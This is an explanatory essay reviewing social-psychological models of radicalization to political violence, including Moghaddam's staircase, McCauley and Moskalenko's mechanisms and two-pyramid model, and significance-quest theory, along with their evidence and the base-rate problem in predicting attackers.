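# How People Become Radicalized: Social-Psychological Models, Their Evidence, and AI Agents with Memory

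## What does it mean to say that someone was radicalized?

Radicalization is the process by which a person or group comes to hold more extreme views, or take more extreme action, on one side of a conflict. Most research on it tries to explain terrorism, meaning violence against civilians for a political, religious or ideological end. *The trouble with radicalization* (Neumann, 2013) found hardly any academic references to the word in this sense before the early 2000s and links its rise to the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then researchers had largely given up the idea that terrorists are a distinct type of person. *Psychology of Terrorism* (Borum, 2004), a review of the field, concluded that there is no terrorist personality or accurate profile, and that mental illness is not a critical factor. If the people who carry out attacks start out much like everybody else, research needs to explain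 how they changed.

Germaine Lindsay's beliefs changed first, then the people he associated with, then his conduct. Born in Jamaica, he converted to Islam and closely followed Abdullah al-Faisal, one of the most notorious extremist preachers in Britain, whose recordings he played every day. He met Mohammed Khan, who had promoted extremist causes for years, only long afterwards. In July 2005 Lindsay, Khan and two other men, Shehzad Tanweer and Hasib Hussain, bombed London's transport network. Hussain doesn't fit this pattern well. By Neumann's account, he seems to have stumbled into the group, and apart from some remarks in support of al-Qaeda at school, he showed no sign of extremist conviction. Lindsay and Hussain took part in the same attack, but whether both "were radicalized" depends on the definition.

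### Three definitions, three people

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists at Bryn Mawr College, gave the broadest of the well-known definitions of radicalization: "increasing extremity of beliefs, feelings, and actions in support of intergroup conflict". It appeared in a brief from START (2008), a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), they later argued that changes of opinion and changes of action need separate theories.

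*The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) defines radicalization as a movement towards supporting or doing things that other people see as violating important norms, such as the norm against killing civilians. The degree of radicalization depends on how far one goal has displaced a person's other concerns. Someone who supports terrorism while getting on with everyday life is slightly radicalized. A cook or office clerk in a terrorist organization is more radicalized, a fighter more so, and a suicide bomber has given up everything else for the goal.

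Borum (2011) gives the narrowest definition in *Radicalization into Violent Extremism I*. He uses "radicalization" only for the development of extremist ideologies and beliefs. He treats how people come to take part in violence separately, under the term "action pathways".

Who counts as radicalized depends heavily on the definition, as three imaginary cases show. A man tells a pollster that bombing civilians is sometimes justified, but never acts on that belief. A woman plants a bomb because her brother asked her to, and could not explain the cause. A third person campaigns legally for years for an aim that most of the neighbours find outrageous.

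| | McCauley and Moskalenko | Kruglanski and colleagues | Borum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who approves of bombing and does nothing | Radicalized in opinion, not in action | Radicalized to a low degree | Radicalized |
| Woman who bombs for her brother | Radicalized in action, hardly at all in opinion | Radicalized, and further than the man | Not radicalized in the usual sense; on an action pathway |
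| Lawful campaigner | A legal activist who does not justify violence | Depends on whether observers think the campaign breaks an important norm | Depends on whether the aim counts as extremist |

The woman is the only one of the three who has hurt anybody, but under Borum's definition she was not radicalized. Borum intends this, because he thinks many terrorists have only a cursory knowledge of the ideology they act for. Government definitions differ on whether the campaigner could count as radicalized. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police definition quoted by Neumann describes a move from moderate mainstream beliefs to extremist views, which could cover the campaigner. The Danish intelligence service's definition, quoted by Borum, excludes the campaigner because it requires a growing acceptance of undemocratic or violent means.

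A broad definition is more useful here because it covers all three people. Radicalization, in this sense, is a change in beliefs, feelings or actions towards greater support for one side of a conflict, up to supporting or using violence. Radicalization of opinion is a change in what a person believes and feels, whether or not they act. Radicalization of action is a change in what a person does, from inaction through legal activism to illegal and violent acts. Because the definition is so broad, calling someone "radicalized" conveys very little unless one adds in what respect and how far.

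### The quarrel over the word

Some scholars would rather drop the term. Mark Sedgwick taught in Cairo and studied the history of terrorism there until 2007, when he moved back to Europe. He noticed that many views Europeans regarded as radical, such as the belief in a clash of civilizations between Islam and the West, were ones he had met routinely in Egypt. *Radicalism isn't the problem* (Sedgwick, 2019) argues that "radical" indicates a degree of something without indicating what that something is. *The Concept of Radicalization as a Source of Confusion* (Sedgwick, 2010) argues that people use the word with a different meaning and agenda in debates about security, the integration of immigrants and foreign policy. Sedgwick proposed that people stop treating radicalization as an absolute concept.

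Hardly anyone disputes that what counts as radical depends on the time and place. Neumann, who defends the term "radicalization", observes that free speech is a radical principle in North Korea, and that in the 1980s many people in the West thought gay marriage outrageous. Kruglanski and colleagues build this relativity into their definition, in which it is always other people who judge that someone has broken a norm. But relativity is less of a problem for the concept than it first appears. David Mandel, whom Neumann quotes, compares extremism to position and radicalization to velocity. Two observers can disagree about the zero point and still agree on how far and in which direction a person has moved.

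The objection does matter for policy, because officials have to decide which movements to oppose. Sedgwick describes a European country whose counter-radicalization work grew to include campaigns against playground bullying. In another, the authorities used parking restrictions and fire regulations to discourage people from attending a Salafi mosque. Salafism is a strict interpretation of Islam, and the vast majority of its followers are not terrorists. Sedgwick writes that if he had worshipped there, those measures would have convinced him that the government was hostile to Islam.

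A second complaint is that the word hides political causes. Malik (2015), in *Radicalization is not so simple*, calls it code for "that which cannot be spoken about". He thinks it implies that people become terrorists because they have acquired extremist ideas, usually religious ones, in a quite different way from how others come to Marxism or conservatism. On this account, a "conveyor belt" takes them from a grievance or a personal crisis to terrorism. Arun Kundnani made a related charge against the British government in 2015, in a passage that McCauley and Moskalenko reproduce. He wrote that a prime minister's task force still assumed that a particular religious ideology causes al-Qaeda-inspired terrorism, and so the government set out to stop that ideology from circulating.

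Neumann turns the accusation against Borum and the psychologist John Horgan, who want researchers to spend less effort on belief and more on how people get involved in violence. He argues that this shift takes the politics out of political violence. Recruits to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) blew up police stations while Tibetans resisted the occupation of their homeland peacefully, and he argues that the difference makes no sense without the two movements' beliefs about force. He also denies that any serious scholar thinks extremist belief leads by itself to terrorism. That seems right as a description of academic models, but Kundnani's complaint was about a government.

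Neumann's best examples compare one movement with another. Ideology may well explain why Irish republicans took up bombing and Tibetans did not, but it cannot explain why one republican joined the IRA while a neighbour with the same convictions stayed at home. The concept of radicalization also leaves room for politics. START's brief argues that we cannot understand radicalization by studying only the radicalized, because most of its mechanisms depend on action and reaction between the two sides, including the state.

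McCauley and Moskalenko expect that if the word "radicalization" were abolished, new names for the same thing would soon appear. The Belgian scholar Coolsaet reaches much the same conclusion with less enthusiasm in the chapter *Radicalization*, arguing that the concept has explained less than its early advocates hoped but is now too familiar to escape.

### Why so few?

The central difficulty in explaining radicalization is that relatively few people join the fight, even when everyone in a population seems to face the same circumstances. Kruglanski and colleagues credit Marc Sageman, who studied the networks behind al-Qaeda, with asking why.

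McCauley and Moskalenko roughly estimate how many people with radical opinions act on them. In polls, over half of Muslims in the United States and Britain saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam. At least 5 per cent, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. Perhaps hundreds take part in jihadist violence. If the number is 500, one person takes part for every hundred who approve of such bombing. Some of the 500 never held that opinion, so the share of approvers who act must be even lower. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review of research in democratic countries, also puts the share of radicalized people who carry out violence below 1 per cent.

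The same gap between belief and action appears on the far right. Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, believed in a mirror image of the clash of civilizations. Blogs that promote this view attract a lot of traffic, but Sedgwick notes that only a handful of people have acted on it.

These proportions are a problem for any theory that explains radicalization by naming a cause. Suppose that some experience doubles a person's risk of turning to violence, from one in 200 to one in 100. That would be a large effect, but 99 out of every 100 people with the experience would still harm nobody. So besides identifying what violent people have in common, a model has to explain how they differ from the far larger number of people who share those things but don't become violent. Perhaps several conditions must coincide. *Radicalization to Violence* takes this approach, looking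 for combinations of factors in life histories because no single factor has been enough. Or the difference may lie less in motive than in means and opportunity.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Humam al-Balawi is the standard example of opportunity. For months he posted jihadist writing online and did nothing else, until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan and he blew himself up at a US Central Intelligence Agency base in Khost, Afghanistan. Clayton Waagner's turning point was emotional. He held the body of his stillborn granddaughter, thought of abortion, and went on to shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. Case histories like these, both from McCauley and Moskalenko, give the order of events and some idea of what the person felt, but not how many people went through the same thing and threatened nobody.

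Adding more cases of the same kind does not help much. One team that McCauley and Moskalenko cite examined 117 "homegrown" jihadist terrorists from the United States and Britain and found that their strongest common feature was political grievance against the West. The team conceded that many peaceful Muslims may share this grievance. Such a study lacks a comparison group of people who resemble the attackers in belief and background but did not attack.

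Few studies include a comparison group. In 2010 Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslim radicals from the same five countries who held views such as a desire for a caliphate but had not turned to violence. Both groups had experienced some social exclusion and distrusted their governments, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. A study of the terrorists alone could easily have reported all of these as causes. Among other differences, the non-violent radicals were more likely to have had a job, gone to university and taken part in political protest. Even this comparison is shaky, because the researchers built the terrorists' profiles from court records and news reports but interviewed 20 of the radicals in person, so some of the differences may come from the sources.

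Databases of offenders, such as Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States, cover more people but have the same problem. If a third of the people in a database had recently lost a job, researchers would still need to know how many comparable people outside it had done so.

Surveys already include the comparison, since they reach people at every level of sympathy. But they record what people say, and attitudes are a poor guide to acts. McCauley and Moskalenko note that about 45 per cent of college students report suicidal thoughts, while only 5 per cent ever attempt suicide. People who act are also rare. If one person in 20 approves of violence and one in 100 of those will ever act, that is one person in 2,000, so a survey of 1,000 people will probably include none.

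Laboratory experiments are the best way to establish a cause, because researchers assign treatments at random and any difference between the groups must then come from the treatment or from chance. In experiments described by McCauley and Moskalenko, reminders of death increased Iranian students' support for martyrdom missions against the United States and American conservatives' support for extreme military measures against terrorists. But these experiments again measured opinions, shortly after a mild prompt, and researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to find out what makes a person plant a bomb.

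Most findings in this field are correlations, which measure how closely two things go together. The usual measure, r, runs from -1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the two rise together perfectly). It is one kind of effect size, a number that measures how strong an association or effect is.

An invented example shows how strong a correlation of r = 0.20 is. Researchers survey 600 people, of whom 300 feel that society has wronged them. They rank everyone by support for political violence and split the list in the middle. Of the 300 who feel wronged, 180 (60 per cent) land in the upper half, compared with 120 (40 per cent) of the other 300. Because both splits are even, r equals the difference between the two shares, 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20. The association is clear across the group but nearly useless for judging an individual, since 120 of the people who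 feel wronged are in the lower half. It also doesn't show what causes what. Feeling wronged may lead people to support violence, a movement that supports violence may teach its followers that they have been wronged, or something else may produce both.

A meta-analysis combines many such results into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies, which are generally the larger ones. Say a second survey, of 300 people, finds r = 0.30, and a third, of 100 people, finds 0.10. Weighted by the number of people, the average is (600 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.22. Real meta-analyses work the same way but with more refined weights, and researchers also investigate why the studies disagree. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* pooled 127 studies covering 101 factors and found that factors already familiar from research on ordinary crime were among the most important.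 Pooling reduces the chance error of single samples, but it cannot remove a weakness that the samples share. If the studies all measured attitudes by questionnaire, for example, the pooled result is also only about attitudes.

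## Do people reach political violence by stages?

Stage models offer one explanation for why so few people become violent. They treat violence as the end of a sequence that most people leave along the way. If one in ten people at each stage moved on to the next, five such moves would reduce 100,000 people with a grievance to a single attacker. The models list the stages in a fixed order and imply that nobody reaches a later one without passing through the earlier ones.

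### Moghaddam's staircase

Fathali Moghaddam, a psychologist at Georgetown University, proposed the best-known stage model in *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005). He pictures a building with a ground floor, five floors above it and a staircase that narrows towards the top. On each floor a different psychological process affects who stays and who climbs.

Nearly everybody lives on the ground floor, where people judge whether society treats them fairly. Moghaddam emphasizes perceived injustice and relative deprivation (the feeling of having less than one deserves, or less than a comparable group has) rather than poverty itself. This fits the earlier finding, noted by McCauley and Moskalenko, that many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional families.

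People who feel wronged climb to the first floor and look for ways to put things right. Someone who can get a better job, or who trusts the authorities to hear a complaint, has little reason to go further. Those who find no way to put things right climb to the second floor, where they grow angry at whoever they blame. Moghaddam draws on research into displaced aggression, in which people who can't attack the source of their frustration turn on another target. Leaders can encourage this by directing their followers' anger at an outside enemy.

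On the third floor, people adopt a morality that permits terrorism. Moghaddam calls this moral engagement because recruits see themselves as accepting a duty, even if outsiders think they have abandoned one. On the fourth floor, recruits join a terrorist group, divide the world into us and them, and come to see the organization as legitimate. On the fifth floor, they prepare to attack. They count civilians as part of the enemy and dehumanize them, which lets them overcome the inhibitions that ordinarily stop people from killing.

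Moghaddam's central claim is that people see fewer options with each floor they climb. A person on the ground floor can complain, campaign, emigrate or put up with things. At the top, the only option left seems to be to destroy other people, oneself or both. The other options may well still exist, but the person no longer sees them. On this account, prevention works best at the bottom, where a fair hearing would keep people from climbing at all.

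Other stage models appeared at about the same time. Quintan Wiktorowicz studied al-Muhajiroun, a radical Islamist group in Britain, and described four stages. A crisis opens a person to new ideas, friends or activists draw the person in, the recruit accepts the group's leader as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam, and finally the recruit believes that salvation depends on supporting jihad. Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, analysts at the New York Police Department, derived another four-stage model from eleven plots in Western countries. In their model, a person moves from an unremarkable life through religious seeking and indoctrination to accepting a personal duty to fight. McCauley and Moskalenko criticize all three models for much the same reason, which is that they treat the move from approving of violence to taking part in it as just one more step, although nearly everyone stops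 there.

### What happens between the floors

*Terrorism as a process* (Lygre, Eid and colleagues, 2011) reviewed research bearing on the staircase and found support for most of the psychological processes that Moghaddam assigned to the floors, but not for the transitions between floors. The processes come largely from general social psychology, where researchers usually study them one at a time and in people who have nothing to do with terrorism. One experiment can show that unfair treatment makes people angry, and another that members of a close group look down on outsiders, but neither can show that the same person goes through both in that order, or that someone who hadn't become angry would never have joined the group.

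Some people apparently take the steps in a different order. Marc Sageman gives examples of militants who developed a radical ideology only after joining a group through relatives or friends, which puts Moghaddam's fourth floor before his third. Hasib Hussain, who seems to have joined the London bombers by chance, may be another example. Nobody has specified how long a floor takes or how to tell which floor a person is on, so a defender of the model could explain away almost any counterexample by saying that the person climbed the missing floor quickly or without anyone noticing.

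An earlier thesis, *Terrorisme* (Lygre, 2009), describes the staircase as a general framework for organizing what psychologists know and directing further research. The floors may serve that more modest purpose well enough, but without the fixed order, the staircase is a list of processes rather than a stage model.

### Twelve mechanisms

*Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) lists twelve mechanisms, or means by which radicalization happens, and sorts them by whether they work on individuals, groups or whole publics.

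| Level | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | A person seeks revenge for harm to themselves or people close to them |
| Individual | Political grievance | A person reacts to events that hurt a group or cause they care about |
| Individual | Slippery slope | Small acts for a radical group lead to larger ones |
| Individual | Love | A person follows a friend, partner or relative into the group |
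| Group | Extremity shift | Like-minded people become more extreme through discussion |
| Group | Cohesion under isolation and threat | Members who can trust only one another adopt the group's moral standards |
| Group | Competition for the same supporters | Rival groups try to outdo one another |
| Group | Condensation | Conflict with the state drives away the less committed and hardens the rest |
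| Group | Fissioning | Disputes inside a group split it into hostile factions |
| Mass | Jujitsu politics | Terrorists provoke the state into an overreaction that wins them support |
| Mass | Hate | A public comes to see the enemy as less than human |
| Mass | Martyrdom | One person's self-sacrifice mobilizes others |

Love matters partly because terrorists need recruits who won't betray them, and in practice these are friends, lovers and family. Researchers who studied the German underground of the 1970s found surprisingly many couples and siblings in it. Sometimes a small political group in Italy or Germany voted on whether to go underground, and if the vote was in favour, all the members went together. It is hard to believe that every member had reached the same stage by the time of the vote.

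Condensation is the mechanism that looks most like a staircase. A movement with weak support holds a march or a sit-in, and the police respond harshly. Most of the protesters decide that the risk is too great and give up. Others, often because the police have killed or jailed a comrade, come back prepared to do more. After several rounds of this, a tiny remnant goes underground as a terrorist cell. The Red Brigades in Italy, the Red Army Faction in Germany and the Weather Underground in the United States all came out of student protest in roughly this way. Volker Speitel had supported imprisoned members of the Red Army Faction. He recalled that "reflection was not possible anymore" when one of them, Holger Meins, died on hunger strike, after which Speitel took up arms.

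Seen from outside, condensation looks like the narrowing that Moghaddam describes, with fewer people and more extreme methods at every round. But part of the increase in extremity comes from selection. If the ninety most moderate members leave a group of a hundred, the group's average opinion becomes more extreme even if the remaining ten have not changed their minds. A stage model attributes the whole increase to personal development.

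Other mechanisms on the list have little to do with any one person's development. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a Marxist organization, took up suicide bombing when it began to seem irrelevant during the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, even though its materialist doctrine fit poorly with martyrdom. An older Armenian organization set up its own anti-Turkish terrorist group after a newer group won support in the diaspora by attacking Turks. Hate can also spread among people who have never met the enemy. During the Second World War, about half of American soldiers favoured wiping out the whole Japanese nation after victory, and soldiers still training at home were even more likely to favour it than those who had been in combat.

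Radicalisation Research's *Mechanisms of political radicalization*, an online summary of the article, points out that it offers a number of pathways but no single theory of why a person takes one and not another. The criticism is fair, because with twelve mechanisms to choose from, a researcher can fit at least one to almost any terrorist after the fact. McCauley and Moskalenko recognize part of this problem. They warn that counting the terrorists who had suffered personally would give only an upper limit on the number moved by revenge, since some victims might never have turned violent without linking their own suffering to that of their people. The list is therefore hard to refute, whereas Moghaddam at least proposed an order that evidence could contradict.

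### One pyramid becomes two

The 2008 article described people moving up a single pyramid. The base was everyone who sympathized with the terrorists' goals, such as everyone in Northern Ireland who agreed with "Brits out", and the apex was the terrorists. In *The ABC Model*, a comment on a rival account, McCauley (2020) admits that this pyramid conflated ideas with actions. By then he and his colleagues had spent a decade promoting a two-pyramid model to replace it. McCauley and Moskalenko set out the levels of both pyramids in full in 2017.

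| | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Feels a personal moral obligation to take up violence | Terrorist: takes illegal action that targets civilians |
| Third level | Justifier: thinks violence for the cause is justified | Radical: takes illegal action for the cause |
| Second level | Sympathizer: believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Activist: takes legal political action |
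| Base | Neutral: does not care about the cause | Inert: does nothing |

People can skip levels going up or down, and they can be high in one pyramid and low in the other. A woman who plants a bomb because her brother asked her to is at the top of the action pyramid but near the bottom of the opinion pyramid. Wafa Idriss, the first female Palestinian suicide bomber, seems to have carried out her attack within two weeks of deciding to become one. McCauley and Moskalenko believe such leaps attract notice because they are uncommon, but they did not study this systematically. They accept that the path to violence is usually gradual, but not that everyone has to take the same steps.

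They separate opinion from action mainly because about 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. People also join violent groups out of love, for status or adventure, or because they have lost their old ties and are open to new company, and some of them adopt the ideology only later or never. Wicker reviewed research on attitudes and behaviour in 1969 and concluded that people's attitudes were more likely to be weakly related or unrelated to what they did than closely related. The gap is especially wide for extreme behaviour. In one study, as many as 91 per cent of college students reported having thought about killing someone.

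Radical opinion and radical action may also have different causes. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that mass-level mechanisms change public opinion, while individual and group mechanisms bring people to act. McCauley's figures from internet polls of American Muslims suggest that two levels of the same pyramid can also change separately. The share who saw the war on terrorism as a war against Islam fell from 47 per cent in January 2016 to 30 per cent in June and was 32 per cent in October. The share who thought violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified hardly changed, going from 10 per cent to 8 and then 9. If justifiers were simply sympathizers who had gone one step further, we would expect such a large fall in sympathy to reduce their number eventually, but three polls in ten months are too few to show whether it does.

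### Ninety-nine false alarms

The 99 per cent figure means that looking for future attackers by their opinions would produce mostly false alarms. Of 10,000 people with radical opinions, at most about 100 will act. A security service that investigated all 10,000 would therefore investigate at least about 9,900 people who were never going to hurt anybody, or 99 for each attacker.

Even a good second test would flag many more harmless people than attackers. Suppose investigators could pick out 80 of the 100 attackers and would wrongly flag only one in ten of the others, which would be remarkably good for this field. They would flag 990 harmless people along with the 80, or about 12 false alarms for each attacker found. They would miss the other 20 attackers, as well as everyone who turns to violence without first holding radical opinions.

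The investigations themselves also do harm. McCauley and Moskalenko warn that a government that targets ideas multiplies its enemies by a hundred. They cite France, where police responded to the attacks of November 2015 by breaking down doors and searching homes without warrants, mostly those of Muslims. In their view, this gave Islamic State, which had inspired the attacks, the overreaction it wanted.

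The 99 per cent figure is rough because it counts as radical everyone who tells a pollster that suicide bombing is sometimes justified, which takes no commitment to say. People who feel a personal duty to fight, at the very top of the opinion pyramid, are surely fewer, and a larger share of them may act. The false-alarm rate for this group could therefore be much lower than 99 per cent, but McCauley's poll questions cover only sympathy and justification, so they don't measure it.

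### Do ideas still matter?

Opinions may still make a difference to who becomes violent, despite the false alarms. The 99 per cent for one country comes from rough figures: a million adult Muslims, of whom 50,000 approve of suicide bombing in defence of Islam, and 500 people who take part in jihadist violence. If 400 of the 500 were approvers, 0.8 per cent of approvers would act, compared with about 0.01 per cent of everyone else, so approvers would be about 76 times as likely to act. If only 100 of the 500 were approvers, they would still be nearly five times as likely. In both cases, more than 99 per cent of approvers would take no part in the violence.

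McCauley and Moskalenko write that radical opinions are neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorist violence. They may be right, but that would not show that such opinions are unimportant. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet it is a major cause. To judge how much radical opinions matter, one needs to know how many of the people who act held them beforehand, and the 99 per cent figure does not measure that.

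Some of McCauley and Moskalenko's own material suggests that ideas play a role. In one study they describe, researchers sorted fifteen extremist groups by their record of violence and then analysed the text of the groups' websites. Activist and radical groups differed little, but terrorist groups showed a stronger concern with power and less complex thinking. But a group may use its website to justify what it is already doing, so the violence could have caused the difference. Lone attackers are harder to fit into the model, since they often leave a manifesto that names a political grievance, and McCauley and Moskalenko concede that those driven by sympathy for victims challenge it.

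Humam al-Balawi is their example of a man whose radical opinions did not lead to action until he had an opportunity. But McCauley reports that al-Balawi also wrote of the shame he would have felt if he had refused the bomb vest. A man without his opinions would hardly have felt that shame, so his beliefs help to explain why he took the opportunity, even if the opportunity explains the timing.

McCauley's later work gives ideas a more definite role. *The role of ideas in radicalization to terrorism* (McCauley, 2024) contrasts ideology and narrative with three narrower kinds of idea from research on social movements. A diagnostic frame identifies what is wrong and who is to blame, a prognostic frame sets out what to do about it, and a motivational frame gives reasons to take part. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) keeps the two pyramids but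 emphasizes diagnostic and prognostic frames along with group dynamics. It also calls for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, because believing that others approve or disapprove can encourage or discourage political violence. The companion chapter, *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026), keeps the three levels and counts the loss of social ties among the individual mechanisms.

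The distinction between frames helps explain a practice that McCauley reports from Britain. Parole officers who supervise people convicted of terrorism offences have found it useful to stop arguing about the grievance. They grant that Western forces are doing terrible things in Muslim countries, then ask whether jihadist violence does anything to lessen Muslim suffering. The officers accept the diagnosis but dispute the remedy, so they are still trying to change a belief. McCauley is therefore not quite right to describe this as giving up on changing opinions in order to change actions. McCauley calls the approach promising but gives no results from a trial.

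### Does activism lead to violence?

People use the conveyor belt image for two claims. One is that extremist ideology leads believers to violence, the version Malik attacked. The other is that legal activism leads to violence. A US State Department report described terrorists as turning aggrieved people "by stages, into sympathizers, supporters, and, ultimately, members of terrorist networks". On that view, a group such as Hizb ut-Tahrir, which wants to restore a caliphate but does not share al-Qaeda's violent means, is a source of recruits, and governments should watch it closely or perhaps ban it. But Hizb ut-Tahrir might equally be a competitor that draws away people al-Qaeda wants.

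In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) tried to find out which view is closer to the truth. They wrote two short questionnaires, the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales, in which people rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The four activism statements are about joining, giving money to or volunteering for an organization that defends the rights of their group, and travelling an hour to a rally. The four radicalism statements are about continuing to support such an organization even if it sometimes breaks the law or resorts to violence, joining a protest that might turn violent, and attacking police they saw beating members of their group.

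The first sample was 140 American students, nearly all from two small colleges and most of them women, who answered about whichever group they felt closest to. The second was 146 students in Kiev, whom the researchers approached in January 2005, just after the mass protests of the Orange Revolution. They answered once about their country and once about their political party. In both samples the items fell into two clusters, one legal and one illegal or violent. The two scales were related but far from identical, with correlations of 0.42 among the Americans and, among the Ukrainians, 0.37 for country and 0.57 for party.

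The conveyor belt theory predicts that many activists become radicals and that most radicals started as activists. These two predictions are easy to confuse. In the table, a student counts as ready for a kind of action if their average score was 5 or above.

| | Ready for activism | Ready for radicalism | Ready for both | Share of would-be activists also ready for radicalism | Share of would-be radicals also ready for activism |
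|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students, own group | about 92 | 17 | 16 | 17% | 94% |
| Ukrainian students, country | 46 | 12 | 5 | 11% | 42% |
| Ukrainian students, party | 15 | 8 | 5 | 33% | 63% |

Most people who were ready for activism were not ready for anything illegal, which counts against the first prediction. The second prediction looks much better among the Americans, since 16 of the 17 would-be radicals were also would-be activists. But activism was so popular among the Americans that about 11 of the 17 would have been ready for it by chance. Among the Ukrainians, 5 people were ready both for activism and to break the law for their country, when chance would produce about 4. For the party, the overlap was much larger than chance would produce. Each row has only 8 to 17 would-be radicals, so one or two students could change the percentages a good deal.

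Moskalenko and McCauley relied more on another test. If radicalism is just a further stage of activism, the people who identify most strongly with their group should score high on both. In both countries, students who considered their country more important were readier for activism (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28) but not for radicalism (-0.10 and 0.06). Among the Americans, the importance of one's ethnic group correlated with radicalism but not significantly with activism. Only the Ukrainians' attachment to a political party correlated with both.

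Among the Ukrainian students, activism for their country also correlated moderately with activism for their party (0.47), while radicalism for the two correlated much more strongly (0.81). Some people may be disposed to break the law for any cause. Alternatively, there may be a threshold that, once crossed, makes people more willing to act illegally for whatever they care about, which would bring back something like a stage, though only one. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

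A third study used an internet panel representative of the US population and asked about past political acts as well as intentions. Across all three studies, Moskalenko and McCauley found "only mixed support" for the conveyor belt. Later research has confirmed that the two scales are distinct. *Bifactor analyses provide uncorrelated measures of activism intentions and radicalism intentions* (2021) reports that subsequent studies consistently found the same pattern, in which the scales correlate with each other but relate differently to other variables. Opozda-Suder, Łopatkiewicz and Michel (2025) developed a Polish version and tested it on 767 students in *The Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales (ARIS)*.

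Moskalenko and McCauley say explicitly that radicalism in their sense is not terrorism, and that a study of mostly non-violent people cannot show who would go on to attack civilians. Students score as more radical if they say they would keep supporting an organization that sometimes breaks the law, or would fight a policeman to protect a friend. The scales also measure only what people think they would do. Stated intentions predict fairly well whether people recycle newspapers, but this is weak evidence that they predict who will attack the police.

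Studies of actual terrorists give no clear answer either. The Weather Underground emerged from a legal student movement, but Bartlett, Birdwell and King found that the non-violent radicals in their comparison were more likely than the terrorists to have taken part in political protest, the opposite of what a conveyor belt would produce. McCauley and Moskalenko now list promoting non-violent activism among their model's policy implications. That seems sensible, but it rests more on the weakness of the case for the conveyor belt than on evidence that activism keeps people from violence.

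### Following the same people over time

A list of risk factors implies that the more of them people have, the more likely they are to become violent, whatever order the factors arrived in. Unlike a list, a stage model implies that everyone who reaches a late stage has gone through the earlier ones in the same order, and that the causes change from one stage to the next. Unfair treatment might move people off the ground floor of Moghaddam's staircase but have no influence on who joins a cell, which might depend on whom they know. If so, a programme that reduced discrimination would have a large effect on people at the bottom of the staircase and none on those near the top.

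A single survey cannot test these predictions. Suppose researchers find 300 people who are angry about an injustice, 60 of whom justify violence, and nobody who justifies violence without being angry. A stage model in which anger comes first predicts this pattern, but the results would be the same if the 60 had first adopted the justification from a friend and become angry afterwards. Researchers have to question the same people more than once to find out which came first.

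Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, came closer than most to testing whether people reach political violence by stages. They based a typology of outward, detectable behaviour on the New York police model and applied it to Americans convicted of terrorism offences inspired by al-Qaeda's ideology. Offenders' life histories can show whether they went through the stages in the expected order, but studies of offenders alone cannot show how many people stopped after the early stages.

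Moghaddam later co-authored a looser model. *Terrorism, radicalization and de-radicalization* (Doosje, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes only three phases, in which a person becomes sensitive to radical ideas, then joins a group, then acts. Within each phase, it lists individual, group and societal factors. This model is closer to McCauley and Moskalenko's list than the staircase was, but it still puts the phases in an order, which would need to be tested.

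As of 2020, McCauley knew of no repeated measurements of radicalization in real individuals that could be used to plot how their opinions and actions changed. This is probably because such a study would be difficult to carry out. If one in a hundred people with radical opinions ever acts, researchers who wanted to watch 50 people become violent would have to find at least 5,000 with such opinions, keep in touch with them for years and rely on them to answer truthfully. And if one of the 50 mentioned a plan to bomb something, the researchers would have to try to prevent it instead of continuing to observe.

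## Does the need to matter lead people to extremism?

McCauley and Moskalenko list revenge, love and political grievance as separate mechanisms of radicalization. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, traces motives like these to a single need, the need to matter. In his significance-quest theory, he tries to explain what people gain from joining a violent cause, and why others respond to the same need in harmless or even admirable ways.

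### How the theory works

Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, define significance as social worth, meaning the respect of the people whose good opinion one wants. People feel significant when they live up to values they share with those people, such as courage, wealth, beauty or kindness. Significance isn't quite the same as self-esteem. A civil-rights leader in the 1960s could think well of himself while much of the country treated him with contempt, and on this theory the contempt was probably what moved him to act.

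Everyone needs to matter, but nobody pursues significance all the time. Losing significance through failure, rejection or humiliation can activate the need, and so can the threat of losing it. An insult to a person's nation or religion can have the same effect as a personal one. A chance to gain significance can also activate the need. In 2005 a 20-year-old Iraqi insurgent named Marwan told a *TIME* reporter that the day he made the list of suicide bombers was the happiest of his life. Kruglanski and colleagues think research on terrorism has focused almost entirely on grievance and humiliation and neglected the attraction of glory.

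The need to matter leads to extremism only if it overrides other needs. Most people want to be safe, to do well at work and to be with their families, and these wishes normally keep them from violence. A bomber risks injury, prison and separation from the people he loves. Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019), in *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, argue that when the need to matter becomes dominant, other needs no longer restrain behaviour. They define extremism as serving one dominant need while sacrificing other basic needs. By this definition, someone who gives up a career and a marriage for a peaceful cause is also an extremist.

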